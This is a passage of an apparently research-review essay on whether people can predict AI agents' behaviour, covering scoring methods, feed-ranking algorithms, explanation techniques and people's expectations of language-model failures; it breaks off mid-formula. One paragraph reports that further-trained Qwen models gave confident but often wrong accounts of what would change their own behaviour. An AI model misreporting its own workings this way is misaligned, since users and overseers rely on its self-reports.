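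Of 86 people, ten predicted the first move correctly, three the second, three the third, and 80 the fourth. Random guessing among 36 squares would give about two correct answers, so people did hardly better than chance on the second and third moves. With almost everyone wrong on those two moves and right on the fourth, there was little room for the explanations to make a difference. There were no significant differences between groups that had seen different explanations.

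They therefore propose giving partial credit, using the agent's own opinion of each move. The simplest measure is the loss in value:

LV = V(agent's move) − V(predicted move)

V is the agent's estimate of how good a move is, which in this game was the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. If the agent's move has a value of 0.40, a person who predicts a square worth 0.37 loses 0.03, and one who predicts a square worth 0.05 loses 0.35. Both are wrong, but the first evidently understood more. When values have no clear meaning, researchers can instead count how many places apart the predicted move and the agent's move are in the agent's ranking. They can also turn these ranks into school grades, with an A for any of the agent's top four squares.

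Grading the predictions this way raised scores for the second and third moves from very low to very high, because nearly everyone had missed the exact square but most had picked one that the agent ranked highly. Scores on these moves still differed little between people. Only the first move produced a useful spread of grades, and it gave the study its only statistically significant result. Partial credit can recover information that right-or-wrong scoring loses, but it cannot make a badly chosen move a good test question.

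*Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024) compared two groups who used different designs of an explanation interface, one of them revised to suit a wider range of users. Participants made 17 predictions across three games, and the researchers scored the predictions by loss in value. The two groups' predictions were almost identical on 11 of the 17.

Partial credit also makes the choice of baseline more important. A person who guesses at random on a 36-square board will earn an A about 11 percent of the time, but will name the exact square only about 3 percent of the time. A good player who has never seen the agent will do much better than chance, because good players tend to agree on which squares are worth taking. A low loss in value may therefore show only that the person plays well. Researchers could correct for this with an own-answer baseline, which is the loss for the move each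 person would have made themselves.

Loss in value also reflects what matters to the agent, which may not be what matters to the person. Two moves may be equally good for winning the game but leave a teammate in very different positions. Someone who expects a partner to defend the left when it is about to defend the right has made a serious mistake, even if the partner rates both options the same.

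### When the agent is a partner

In a shared task, the question "What will your partner do next?" may not have a definite answer, because the agent's next move can depend on what the person does. Suppose a person and an agent are cooking together and one onion is left. If the person picks up the onion, the agent will fetch a plate, and if the person fetches a plate, the agent will pick up the onion. Whether a prediction that the agent will fetch a plate is right therefore depends on a choice the person has yet to make. The person can even make the prediction come true, for example by standing in front of the onion.

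Researchers could deal with this by asking for conditional predictions: "If you take the onion, what will the agent do? If you take a plate, what will it do?" They could save the state of the game, run the agent from that point after each move, and score both predictions. This would also test whether the person understands that their behavior affects the agent's, which a single prediction can't show.

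Some evidence suggests that people expect agents whose moves depend on each other to plan as a team. In *Theory of Minds* (2019), people saw a game with three hunters and chose the most likely next action for each. A computer model in which the hunters planned as a team matched these predictions better than one in which each hunter only reasoned about what the others would do. However, the study used the predictions to test the model and did not report how often they were correct. The participants also watched the hunters rather than playing alongside them.

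Experiments that stop people partway through a game with an AI partner and ask them to predict its next move are hard to find. Studies of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and Overcooked, a cooking game in which players share a kitchen, usually report team scores and what people thought of their partner. Researchers could ask for predictions by freezing the game at random moments, as in SAGAT. Few do, probably in part because a freeze might disrupt a fast game, and because many of these studies aim to build a better partner, for which the team's score is the natural measure.

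Some researchers infer people's beliefs from their behavior instead. *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) describes a method that uses only a person's actions to work out which of several possible models of a robot they hold. Among 92 people, it picked the right model 45.2 percent of the time, and the right model was among its first two guesses 78.5 percent of the time. This avoids interrupting anyone, but it can only choose among models the researchers thought of beforehand.

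*Human-Robot Cross-Training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013) compared the models held by a person and a robot working together. Cross-training is a practice from human teams in which members swap jobs to learn what the others need. Thirty-six people worked with a robot on a task in which one partner placed screws and the other drilled them. Some people prefer to place all the screws first, while others want each one drilled as soon as it is in position. The robot estimated how likely the person was to take each action next in a given situation, and updated these estimates as the two swapped roles. The researchers measured how uncertain the robot remained about the person's next action, and how well its plan matched the one the person said they preferred.

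The models converged more after cross-training than in a comparison group that trained the robot by rating its actions. But most of this convergence probably came from changes in the robot's model, because the robot was learning what the person wanted. A person who has taught a robot their own way of working can easily predict its moves by assuming it will do what they want. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether people can learn the habits of an agent that doesn't adapt to them.

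*Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that records people's beliefs about a partner in much more detail, but both partners were human. Twenty-five pairs worked together on a map. The Guide could see a route, and the Follower had to draw it from the Guide's text messages. Each session paused when the drawing was 25, 50 and 75 percent complete, and participants said what they thought their partner intended. Afterwards, they went through their own actions one at a time, 2,987 in all, and labeled what they had believed at each moment. The labels for beliefs about their partner ranged from "understood and aligned" to "misunderstood or misaligned".

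These labels show how people read a partner at each step, but not whether they were right. Because participants added most of them after the session, some may also reflect what they learned later. In the study's prediction task, language models instead try to predict the people. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, correctly predicted what type of action the Follower would take next 56 to 59 percent of the time. Adding the Follower's own labels raised this by only about two percentage points.

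People's impressions of a partner may not reflect how well the pair performs. In about half of the sessions, the Guide could watch the Follower's drawing as it progressed. In the sessions that the researchers used to train language models, participants in these pairs labeled their partner "understood and aligned" for about 66 percent of actions, compared with 49 percent in pairs where the drawing was hidden. Yet the finished routes were no more accurate. Across all sessions, 65 percent of the drawing matched the correct route when the Guide could see it and 67 percent when the Guide could not.

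## What makes an agent easy or hard to predict?

After 50 practice cases, workers could predict Vicki's exact answer about half the time, but nobody became better at predicting the tank over 14 decisions. The number of cases may explain part of this difference. The agents' habits may explain some of the rest, because it is much easier to learn that Vicki usually answers "no" to "Is it raining?" than to learn how the tank chose among similar enemies.

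Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) argue in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* that people will predict an algorithm accurately if and only if the idea behind it is available, compact and aligned, no matter how complicated the algorithm is inside. For example, most people could predict which social media posts a large language model will classify as political, although nobody can follow the billions of numbers it uses to decide.

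### Available, compact and aligned

Popowski and colleagues tested the theory on algorithms that rank the posts in a social media feed. An idea is available if it comes easily to mind in that setting. Ranking by likes is available because every post displays its likes and people know that platforms use them, whereas hardly anyone would think to look for ranking by the share of commas in a post's punctuation.

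An algorithm is compact if its behavior fits a single idea. That idea can have several parts, as long as people already think of them together. Likes, views and retweets, for example, can all count as "engagement". One algorithm that was not compact favored either good or bad writing, depending on whether a post had more likes than the median.

An algorithm is aligned, in the sense used here, if it applies a concept as the person would, whether or not it shares human values. Most people know what a caring post looks like, but the neural network that ranked posts by how caring they were made too many mistakes on political posts to count as aligned.

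The three conditions correspond to three steps in using a mental model, which Popowski and colleagues take from Norman and Johnson-Laird. A person has to notice the relevant signals, combine them into a model, and run the model to get a prediction. If the idea is unavailable, the person never notices the signals. If it isn't compact, they can't combine the signals, and if it isn't aligned, the model gives wrong predictions.

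The table shows nine of the 25 algorithms in the study, with the researchers' own labels.

| Algorithm | Posts it put at the top | Available | Compact | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | Most likes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Severe toxicity | Most toxic, as rated by a neural network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing quality | Best written, as rated by the language model GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First-person pronouns | Most words such as "I" and "we" | No | Yes | Yes |
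| Commas | Highest share of commas in the punctuation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Split quality | Best or worst written, depending on likes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Caring | Most caring, as rated by an error-prone neural network | Yes | Yes | No |
| Noisy likes | Most likes, with random errors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Caring-punctuation | Mix of the caring rating and the share of commas | No | No | No |

### Learning how a feed works

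Each of the 1,250 participants saw posts ranked by only one algorithm, so about 50 people tried to predict each algorithm. They first studied a feed of 12 political posts from real users' feeds on Twitter/X. Six came from the top eighth of the algorithm's ranking and six from the bottom eighth. Participants knew that an algorithm had sorted the posts, but not how. They had to spend at least a minute on the feed and could add more posts to it.

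They then practiced on ten pairs of new posts. Each pair had one post from the top eighth and one from the bottom eighth, and participants predicted which the algorithm would rank higher. They learned after each prediction whether they were right, and could look back at the feed. The test was 30 more pairs without feedback, with a ten-cent bonus for every correct answer after the fifteenth. Finally, participants described how they thought the algorithm worked.

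When an algorithm met all three conditions, participants were right on 85 percent of the pairs. When it failed at least one, they were right on 54 percent, barely more than the 50 percent they would get by guessing. Meeting one or two of the conditions brought no statistically significant benefit.

Participants could predict complex algorithms that met the conditions. These included the toxicity ranking, which came from a neural network that real platforms use for moderation, and two rankings based on GPT-4o's ratings of writing quality and of how factual a post seemed. Participants were far worse at predicting the pronoun count, which needs only a few lines of code.

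The five algorithms that met all the conditions were all easier to predict than any of the other 20. The lowest score among the five was 79.6 percent, and the highest among the other 20 was 61.6 percent. If the labels had nothing to do with predictability, this separation would occur about once in 53,000 times.

### Right predictions from wrong beliefs

Two of the researchers compared each participant's description with the algorithm's real rule and rated the match from 0 (none) to 3 (complete). Their ratings agreed closely. People rated 3 had predicted 97.5 percent of the pairs correctly, compared with 90 percent for people rated 2 and 55 percent for people rated 0. So people who had found the rule rarely had trouble applying it.

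Finding it was much harder. Only 133 of the 1,250 participants had a rating of 2 or 3, and 125 of those 133 had worked with one of the five algorithms that met all the conditions. Popowski and colleagues report that these 125 were 61 percent of the people who saw those algorithms, although with about 50 people per algorithm the share would be closer to half. Either way, many people failed to describe even the predictable algorithms well.

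Participants who missed the rule usually relied on ideas they already had about social media. Of those whose algorithm ignored engagement, 44 percent thought it used likes, views or something similar. Just over half of all participants named a single feature. More than 50 participants said they had added features to their explanation after getting practice questions wrong. In these longer explanations, participants usually listed features without saying how the algorithm combined them. One participant thought the ranking had something to do with views, retweets, the date, and whether the post was about Trump or Biden. Such a description is hard to disprove, because some combination of the features would probably fit whatever the person had seen, but it can't be used to predict which of two posts will rank higher.

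About 8 percent of all participants, roughly 100 people, predicted at least 80 percent of the pairs correctly even though their description of the rule matched the real one weakly or not at all. At most 133 people with a good description scored that high, so at least four in ten of the successful predictors had a poor description.

Some people predicted the algorithm well with a wrong rule because other features of the posts correlated with the real one. Two people whose algorithm counted pronouns made nearly perfect predictions with the rule that posts 15 to 17 days old ranked lower. When the algorithm ranked posts by likes, many people wrongly said that it also used replies, retweets and views, but in every pair they saw, the post with more likes also had more of the other three. Ranking posts from least to most toxic gave the same answer as the writing-quality algorithm on 85 percent of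 pairs.

Rouse and Morris warned that many imperfect models can reproduce the same behavior, and this experiment shows how often that happens with ordinary people. A wrong rule like this works only while the posts stay similar. If the pairs had been chosen so that badly written posts were no more toxic than well-written ones, anyone who relied on toxicity would have had to guess.

### How strong is the theory?

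The theory's main weakness is that "aligned" comes close to meaning "predictable". If a person knows which idea an algorithm uses, and the algorithm applies it as the person would, the person's predictions will be right almost by definition. Adding random errors to a ranking also lowers the best score anyone could reach, so the lower scores for the noisy algorithms are partly built in.

Surprisingly, errors in the algorithm kept one participant in the alignment condition from settling on the correct rule, not just from applying it. This person, who saw a noisy version of the factual ranking, first thought that the algorithm separated news from opinion, which was essentially right, but gave up the idea when it didn't always fit. Popowski and colleagues still consider alignment the most forgiving condition, because participants often kept using rules that worked only about 70 percent of the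 time.

The labels are also open to dispute, because the researchers assigned them by their own judgment. They classed "achievement" as an available idea because people often discuss how social media rewards users for sharing successes. They classed "mentions time" as unavailable. Others might have done the opposite. The researchers also treated each condition as either met or not, although they acknowledge that most algorithms fall in between. They registered the study before running it, which makes it less likely that they fitted the labels to the results.

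An earlier version of the study shows how much can depend on such choices. It included an algorithm that divided likes by views, which the researchers had labeled as not compact. People should therefore have failed to predict it, but they did significantly better than chance. Many had used rules unrelated to the ratio, and accuracy fell when a follow-up study used posts for which these rules no longer worked. The researchers then left this algorithm out of the main study, partly because of the unusually strong correlations and partly because its use of two features made it a borderline case of not being compact. These are reasonable grounds, but they meant that the final test excluded the case that had fit the theory worst.

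The replacement algorithm subtracted twenty times the retweets from the likes and divided the result by the views. Ranking by retweets alone agreed with it on 82 percent of pairs, so a person who noticed only this visible number could have scored at least 20 points more than participants did on average. The theory doesn't explain why most people missed this pattern.

Popowski and colleagues suggest how others could measure the conditions independently. For availability, people could look at the feed and list the rules they think might be behind it. For compactness, researchers could work out how short a description of the rule can be. For alignment, they could compare the algorithm's decisions with those of people applying the same idea. If these measures predicted people's scores on new algorithms, that would be much stronger evidence than agreement with the researchers' own labels.

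The experiment also lacked a group that made predictions without seeing the feed. Many people assume that platforms promote popular posts, so they would probably have predicted the likes algorithm well from the start. This may be why participants predicted it significantly better than the other four algorithms that met all the conditions. The toxicity result is stronger evidence of learning, because few people would guess that a feed puts the most toxic posts at the top.

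Scores would also be lower for two neighboring posts in a real feed, because every pair in the test came from opposite ends of the ranking, where the difference between posts is most obvious.

### From feeds to partners

Ranking posts is very different from playing or working with someone, because the feed algorithms in this study treated each pair of posts separately and did the same thing whatever the participant did. Popowski and colleagues did not test personalized feeds or algorithms that changed over time, and each person spent only about 20 minutes on the task.

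The theory fits some of the results with other agents. The tank's habit of ignoring enemy tanks was simple, but people did not readily think of it. WordBot's hint "plant" for "Paris" fits no idea a guesser is likely to have. But these interpretations are easy to make after the fact. A real test would label an agent's habits before anyone tries to predict them.

Popowski and colleagues point out that predicting an agent's mistakes may require different knowledge from predicting its moves. "It gives the correct answer" is an available, compact and mostly aligned description of a good quiz agent, but it doesn't help a player predict the agent's failures, which may follow no simple rule.

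### Do explanations help?

If finding the rule is the hardest step, an explanation might help by pointing to it. Popowski and colleagues note that explanations highlighting important features can make those features more available. But an explanation can't make an erratic agent regular, and it may replace a simple idea with a complicated one. Their paper cites a 2021 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues as evidence that showing people how a model works can make them worse at predicting it.

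Results from the earlier studies were discouraging, as explanations made no measurable difference to how well people predicted Vicki, and reward bars and saliency maps helped people describe the tank without clearly helping them predict it. The tests by Hase and Bansal, with the movie-review and income networks, covered a wider range of methods:

- LIME gives each of the most influential words or facts a weight for or against the decision.
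- Anchor gives a rule, such as a word whose presence makes the same decision very likely.
- Decision Boundary changes the input step by step until the decision flips.
- Prototype shows the most similar example from a stored set, and uses a network built to decide in this way.
- Composite combines all four.

The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw each kind of explanation. The first two columns group the results by material, and the last two group the same results by type of question.

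| Method | Movie reviews | Income records | Forward questions | Counterfactual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant. With 20 results in the table, chance alone would produce about one such result. The margins of error range from about 8 to 13 points, so some of the other methods may still give a useful benefit. The study offers little support for the idea that more explanation is better. Participants gave Composite some of the highest ratings, but its gains were no larger than those of the separate methods.

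LIME may have worked better on income records because every record contains the same kinds of fact. Someone who learns that a particular fact raises the network's estimate can apply that knowledge to the next record. Movie reviews share few of their important words, so learning that "funny" counted in favor of one review may not help with another.

A person who wants to anticipate an agent also needs to know what would change its behavior, and a list of what was enough to produce that behavior may not show this. In one of Hase and Bansal's failure cases, the network had labeled a review beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor gave "bittersweet" as the reason. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made other changes, and participants had to predict whether the label would change. It did, but only 7 of 13 replies were correct after people had seen explanations.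 Anchor's rule applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it gave no information about what would happen without the word.

### Up or down

Explanations did help in a much simpler task. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, showed 81 people a small grid in which an agent had to reach a green square by going up or down around obstacles. Some obstacles were dangerous to the agent, but participants didn't know which. They predicted the agent's direction on three maps and saw the correct answer each time. The researchers made sure everyone was wrong on the first map by making the obstacles on whichever route a participant chose the dangerous ones. The same obstacles stayed dangerous on the other two maps.

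After each answer, one group read a written explanation, such as that the route down would take the agent close to the dangerous blue obstacles and that "going up feels safer". To produce these explanations, Alabdulkarim and colleagues trained extra neural networks alongside the agent, each of which learned how strongly one source of reward or penalty affected each position on the map. They then compared the agent's route with the one the participant had expected. A second group saw a heat map of the future reward the agent expected at each position, a third saw the average expected reward for each route, and a fourth saw no explanation.

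| Explanation | Right on both later maps |
|---|---|
| In words | 85.7% |
| Average expected reward | 66.7% |
| Heat map | 63.2% |
| None | 55.0% |

Someone guessing would get both maps right 25 percent of the time. The group that read the explanation in words did significantly better than the group that got no explanation. The paper's abstract also claims that this group did better than the groups with other explanations, but those differences were not statistically significant. Each group had only about 20 people, so the difference between 85.7 and 66.7 percent is four people.

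The explanation in words gave participants the one fact they needed, for example that the blue objects were dangerous. Someone who read it before the second map only had to apply it. This kind of explanation would help a person whose household robot kept taking a strange route. But the result doesn't show that the method would help when the agent has many reasons for its behavior, as the tank did, or when a useful explanation can't fit in a sentence.

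### Showing what would have happened

Another way to explain a choice is to show the alternative. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduced a method called COViz and used it on agents that drove a car on a simulated highway. COViz makes the agent take its second-best action, lets it continue as usual for a few steps, and shows the result in a video next to what the agent really did. A viewer might see that the car could have kept its speed by changing lanes, but stayed in its lane.

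The researchers trained three agents that gave different weights to high speed, changing lanes and driving in the right-hand lane. Participants watched four scenes for each agent and then, instead of predicting its next action, said which of two things it gave more weight to, such as speed or changing lanes. This tests a more general belief, which a person might use to predict many actions.

| Average share of correct answers | 115 people, one kind of explanation each | 49 people, all three kinds |
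|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

Combining the bars and videos worked significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. In the second study, participants always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped them, but the first study did not have this problem. Amitai and colleagues suggest that the bars show why the agent chose an action and the videos show what difference the action made.

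These scores are hard to judge. Guessing between two possible answers should be right half the time, which would put every group except the combined one below chance. Amitai and colleagues write that COViz and reward bars each beat random guessing, but they don't give the score that guessing would produce.

With the tank, by contrast, people who saw two kinds of explanation did worse than everyone else on three decisions. The highway participants had only four scenes per agent, with one set of bars and one video for each, and they could go back to the explanations while answering. The combination still seems to have been tiring. In the second study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked it last of the three, and 28 ranked COViz first. One wrote that the combination was "too confusing for me". Ratings of satisfaction and confidence did not differ significantly between the explanations, so a designer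 who relied on people's opinions would probably have picked the wrong one.

### Reasons written by language models

Language models can give reasons for their answers, and researchers test these reasons with a before-and-after design much like Hase and Bansal's. Someone predicts how the model will answer a related question, first from its original answer alone and then with its reasons as well.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the related question is about the same text as the original question. The paper compares a model's own reasons with explanations that describe which parts of the input counted most. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), both people and language models make the two rounds of predictions, which lets researchers check whether language models can stand in for people, who are slower and more expensive to test.

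When language models act as predictors, reading another model's explanations of its own behavior has not reliably helped them. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five models read records of unusual behavior or mistakes by two other models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, and predicted what these two would do if the input were different. Adding the Qwen models' own explanations to the records did not improve the predictions. After the Qwen models were trained further, their explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones worse. The trained models made confident, specific claims about what would change their behavior, and these claims were often wrong.

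The type of task seems to matter too. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cites 2025 research by Limpijankit and colleagues that found explanations help more on skill-based tasks than on knowledge-based ones. This may be because a description of how a model does something also applies to the next case, while a single fact, such as how long monkeys live, doesn't help much with a question about turtles.

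Language models may be a poor substitute for people in these tests. They can bypass the explanations, as the full title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* states. A strong model may submit its own answer to the second question as its prediction, in which case the explanation adds little. People who don't know the answer might gain more from a model's reasons, but they would also be less able to notice false ones.

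### When to expect a benefit

Together, the studies suggest that explanations don't reliably help people predict what an agent will do. They have helped most when they contained a short rule that also held for the next case, such as which objects are dangerous. Maps meant to show which parts of the input a network used have mostly not helped, and people's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to how much it helps them predict. Several of the studies were too small to detect a modest benefit, so they don't show that explanations never work.

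Participants in the feed experiment who had found the whole rule were right on 97.5 percent of the pairs. This suggests a demanding test for any new kind of explanation, in which another group instead gets one plain sentence stating the agent's rule. If people predict no better with the explanation, the sentence is the better choice. If nobody can write such a sentence because the agent's behavior has no short description, there is less reason to expect that an explanation will make the agent predictable.

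## Where do people expect language models to fail, and are they right?

People who use a language model are seldom told where it will fail, so they guess what else it can do from the answers they have seen. They naturally guess that a model that can do a hard task can also do an easier one.

If a person can do a hard task, we can usually expect them to do easier ones. Students learn to add before they learn calculus, and they add constantly while doing calculus, so a student who can solve a calculus problem can almost certainly add two numbers. A language model does not learn in that order, and it can fail because of a question's wording as well as its content. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) describes how models became able to add 50-digit numbers but could still fail at "Add 3913 and 92". The same model might get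 the sum right if the question was "3913 + 92 =". *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) notes that ChatGPT passed a business school course but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry".

Most people wouldn't check a sum as easy as 3913 + 92, so they are especially likely to miss a mistake in it.

### What people conclude from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people get from an answer they have seen to a belief about a question they have not asked. They call this link the human generalization function and write it as

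b(x | x′, f)

Here f is the model, x′ is the question whose answer the person has seen, and x is a new question. The person's estimate of the probability that the model will answer x correctly is b, which ranges from 0 to 1.

To measure it, they asked people in an online survey how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. People then saw how the model had answered a different question and gave a new estimate. Each person did this for 15 pairs of questions and never learned which model it was. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests for language models, on subjects ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles.

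In a pilot survey, most answers didn't change people's beliefs about how a model would do on another question. A correct answer about a TV sitcom, for example, gives people little reason to change their minds about a model's arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs of questions would change people's beliefs, and used it to pick most of the later pairs. As a result, the final dataset of 18,972 examples contains many more changes of mind than a random selection would.

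People's reactions were fairly predictable. BERT scored 0.81 at identifying which of 492 test pairs changed people's beliefs, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. A formula that used only whether the model had answered the first question correctly scored 0.60. BERT's predictions also suggest that wrong answers are more likely than right ones to change people's beliefs, and that people take difficulty into account. For example, people learn little about a model's chemistry when it gets an easy question about colors right, but they are more likely to doubt it on chemistry when it gets that question wrong.

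### Why a more capable model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues imagine two models. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn before multivariable calculus. After a few questions, a user correctly concludes that A is only good for arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that B can do all three. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind, and the user earns one point for each right answer.

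| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the user hands over | 100 | 300 |
| Right answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 |
| Score if a mistake costs 1 point | 100 | 100 |
| Score if a mistake costs 9 points | 100 | −700 |

Model B can answer every question that model A can, and 100 more, yet still do worse when mistakes have serious consequences, if the user gives it questions it can't answer. Vafa and colleagues prove that this can happen with any two such models, as long as neither gets everything right or everything wrong. The proof shows only that some way of choosing questions would put the weaker model ahead, not that people choose questions that way.

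To study that, they scored how well people's beliefs matched the real answers of eight models. The score for one question is

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the person's belief that it will. A person earns credit for confidence in right answers and for doubt about wrong ones, and α sets how much the doubt counts. Someone who gains one point from a right answer and loses α points from a wrong one should use the model only when b is above α/(1 + α). With α = 1, that threshold is 50 percent, and with α = 99 it is 99 percent. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. The table shows four of the eight models.

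| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, a small model | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2, largest version | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models at the 50 percent threshold and the worst at 99 percent. The scores at 99 percent are close and come from only 500 sampled pairs of questions, so their order may be partly luck. The beliefs are also estimates, made by a BERT model trained on people's replies.

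The similarity of the scores is more informative than their order. With α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions the model got wrong, and is roughly the average doubt people would have that the model could answer them. That average was about 38 percent for GPT-4 and 39 percent for Alpaca. GPT-4 made far fewer mistakes, but people were no better at predicting them. The survey didn't name the models, so people could only come to trust GPT-4 more by seeing it answer correctly. It did so more often, which also raised their expectations for the questions it would fail.

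Some of the failures are hard to anticipate. Llama-2 correctly answered a question about David Hume's moral philosophy, but failed to say who had clearly done wrong, a person who stabbed someone in the heart or a person who took away a son's games for skipping school. It also correctly tracked the positions of players on a soccer team in one question, but got a nearly identical question wrong.

All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and respondents saw only one answer before revising their beliefs. Real users see many more answers and know something about a model's reputation. Vafa and colleagues expect the human generalization function to change as people learn more about language models.

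### Easy questions are not safe questions

Zhou and colleagues tested whether models make fewer mistakes on questions that people find easy. They used 32 models from three families, and GPT-4 was the most advanced model. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science, and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. They used participants' judgments to give each question a difficulty score from 0 to 100, which estimates the percentage of people who would get it wrong. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, and a 16-letter anagram scored 97.

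In general, the harder a question was for people, the less often the models got it right, so the natural guess that models fail on hard questions is useful. But the models still failed on some of the easiest questions. The LLaMA models, from Meta, never reached 60 percent correct, even at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 was an exception on science questions, which it answered almost perfectly up to medium difficulty. Newer models improved mostly on harder questions. GPT-4, for example, did better than GPT-3.5 on medium and hard questions but didn't clearly improve on easy ones.

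Older models often failed by giving a reply that didn't answer the question, which users could see at once. Later models, trained to follow instructions, more often gave plausible wrong answers, and they did not become much more likely to decline a question as it got harder. The oldest models were in one respect the easiest to predict, because they couldn't even add 20 and 183, so nobody relied on them for addition.

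In a second study, participants judged whether models' answers were right. They often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they could recognize as difficult. Zhou and colleagues called the results safe only for easy additions and many of the anagrams, where participants missed few mistakes. Both are simple to check. For example, anyone can see whether a word uses the right letters. Most participants were not experts in the subjects, and specialists might have done better.

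None of these models could use a calculator or other tools, or the more advanced reasoning methods that came later. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that models with these abilities may behave differently. A model that uses a calculator for arithmetic is unlikely to fail at 3913 + 92, but it may fail at tasks that the earlier models got right.

### Applying human difficulty to a machine

Dreyfuss and Raux asked whether people judge AI by how hard tasks are for humans, even when that is no guide to how the AI will perform. They call this human projection. It comes from a sensible way of judging people. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a quiz partner is equally likely to be strong or weak.

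| Chance of a right answer | Strong partner | Weak partner |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 95% | 70% |
| Hard question | 50% | 10% |

If the partner misses an easy question, the odds are 30 to 5, or six to one, that they are weak. If they miss a hard one, the odds are only 90 to 50. A right answer is strong evidence of ability only if the question is hard. These inferences depend on the partner finding the same questions easy and hard as everyone else.

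Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schools. They measured a problem's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, solved 82 percent of the problems, compared with 67 percent for people. Its success was unrelated to how hard people found the problems.

They paid 911 participants for accurate predictions about ChatGPT. Each participant estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one problem, saw whether it had solved another, and then estimated the chance for the first problem again. Another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. For every extra percentage point of people who failed a problem, participants' estimates were 0.65 points lower for a person and 0.32 points lower for ChatGPT. The correct figure was about 1 for a person, because difficulty was defined as the share of people who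 failed, and about 0 for ChatGPT. So participants recognized that ChatGPT was different but still relied too much on human difficulty. After seeing an answer, they lost the most confidence when ChatGPT had failed an easy problem and gained the most when it had solved a hard one, as the quiz example would suggest.

Human difficulty predicted the models' mistakes in Zhou and colleagues' study but not in this one, perhaps because the range of difficulty differed. Zhou and colleagues used additions with one to 100 digits, while all the problems here came from school mathematics. Human difficulty may be a good guide to which questions are far too hard for a model, but a poor one for ranking questions that are mostly within its reach.

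### All or nothing

Human projection could lead people to use an AI for everything or for nothing, because someone who sees it beat people at one task will conclude that it is better at the others too. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with an easy and a hard set of problems. The AI was right 66 percent of the time on both sets, while people were right 78 percent of the time on the easy set and 23 percent on the hard set, so the best plan was to use the AI only for the hard problems.

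Participants assigned 30 problems from each set, one at a time, to either a person or the AI, and saw whether their choice had succeeded. They then chose who should do ten more of each kind. For 59 participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. For 58 others, the researchers described it as a "black box" and removed anything that made it seem human.

| Final choice | AI with a name | "Black box" |
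|---|---|---|
| AI only for hard problems (best) | 55% | 73% |
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |

Both differences were statistically significant, so making the AI seem less human helped people notice that its strengths differed from theirs. But some of the mistakes may have come from bad luck instead of projection. Someone who gives 15 easy problems to people and 15 to the AI will see the AI do at least as well as the people about three times in ten by chance.

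A field experiment tested the same idea with Dewey, a real chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and parenting. The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its failed answers. One group saw mistakes a person might make and the other saw stranger ones, but both kinds of answer were equally useless. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is an understandable mistake, while advice on brands of baby food is a strange one.

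Parents who saw the strange mistakes lost more confidence in the chatbot than those who saw understandable ones. When offered a link to either the chatbot or some parenting articles, 39 percent of them chose the chatbot, compared with 49 percent of the other group. Few parents used it later, about six in the first group and 15 in the second. The researchers showed parents only failures, so the parents couldn't tell how often the chatbot failed. Dewey was usually helpful, so parents who were put off by a strange answer may have given up a useful tool.

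### Expectations of an AI teammate

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, compared what people expect of an AI partner and of a human one. They used item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate how able the test-takers are and how difficult the questions are. In their version, the number of questions a person expects a partner to get right is

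x = f(a − d)

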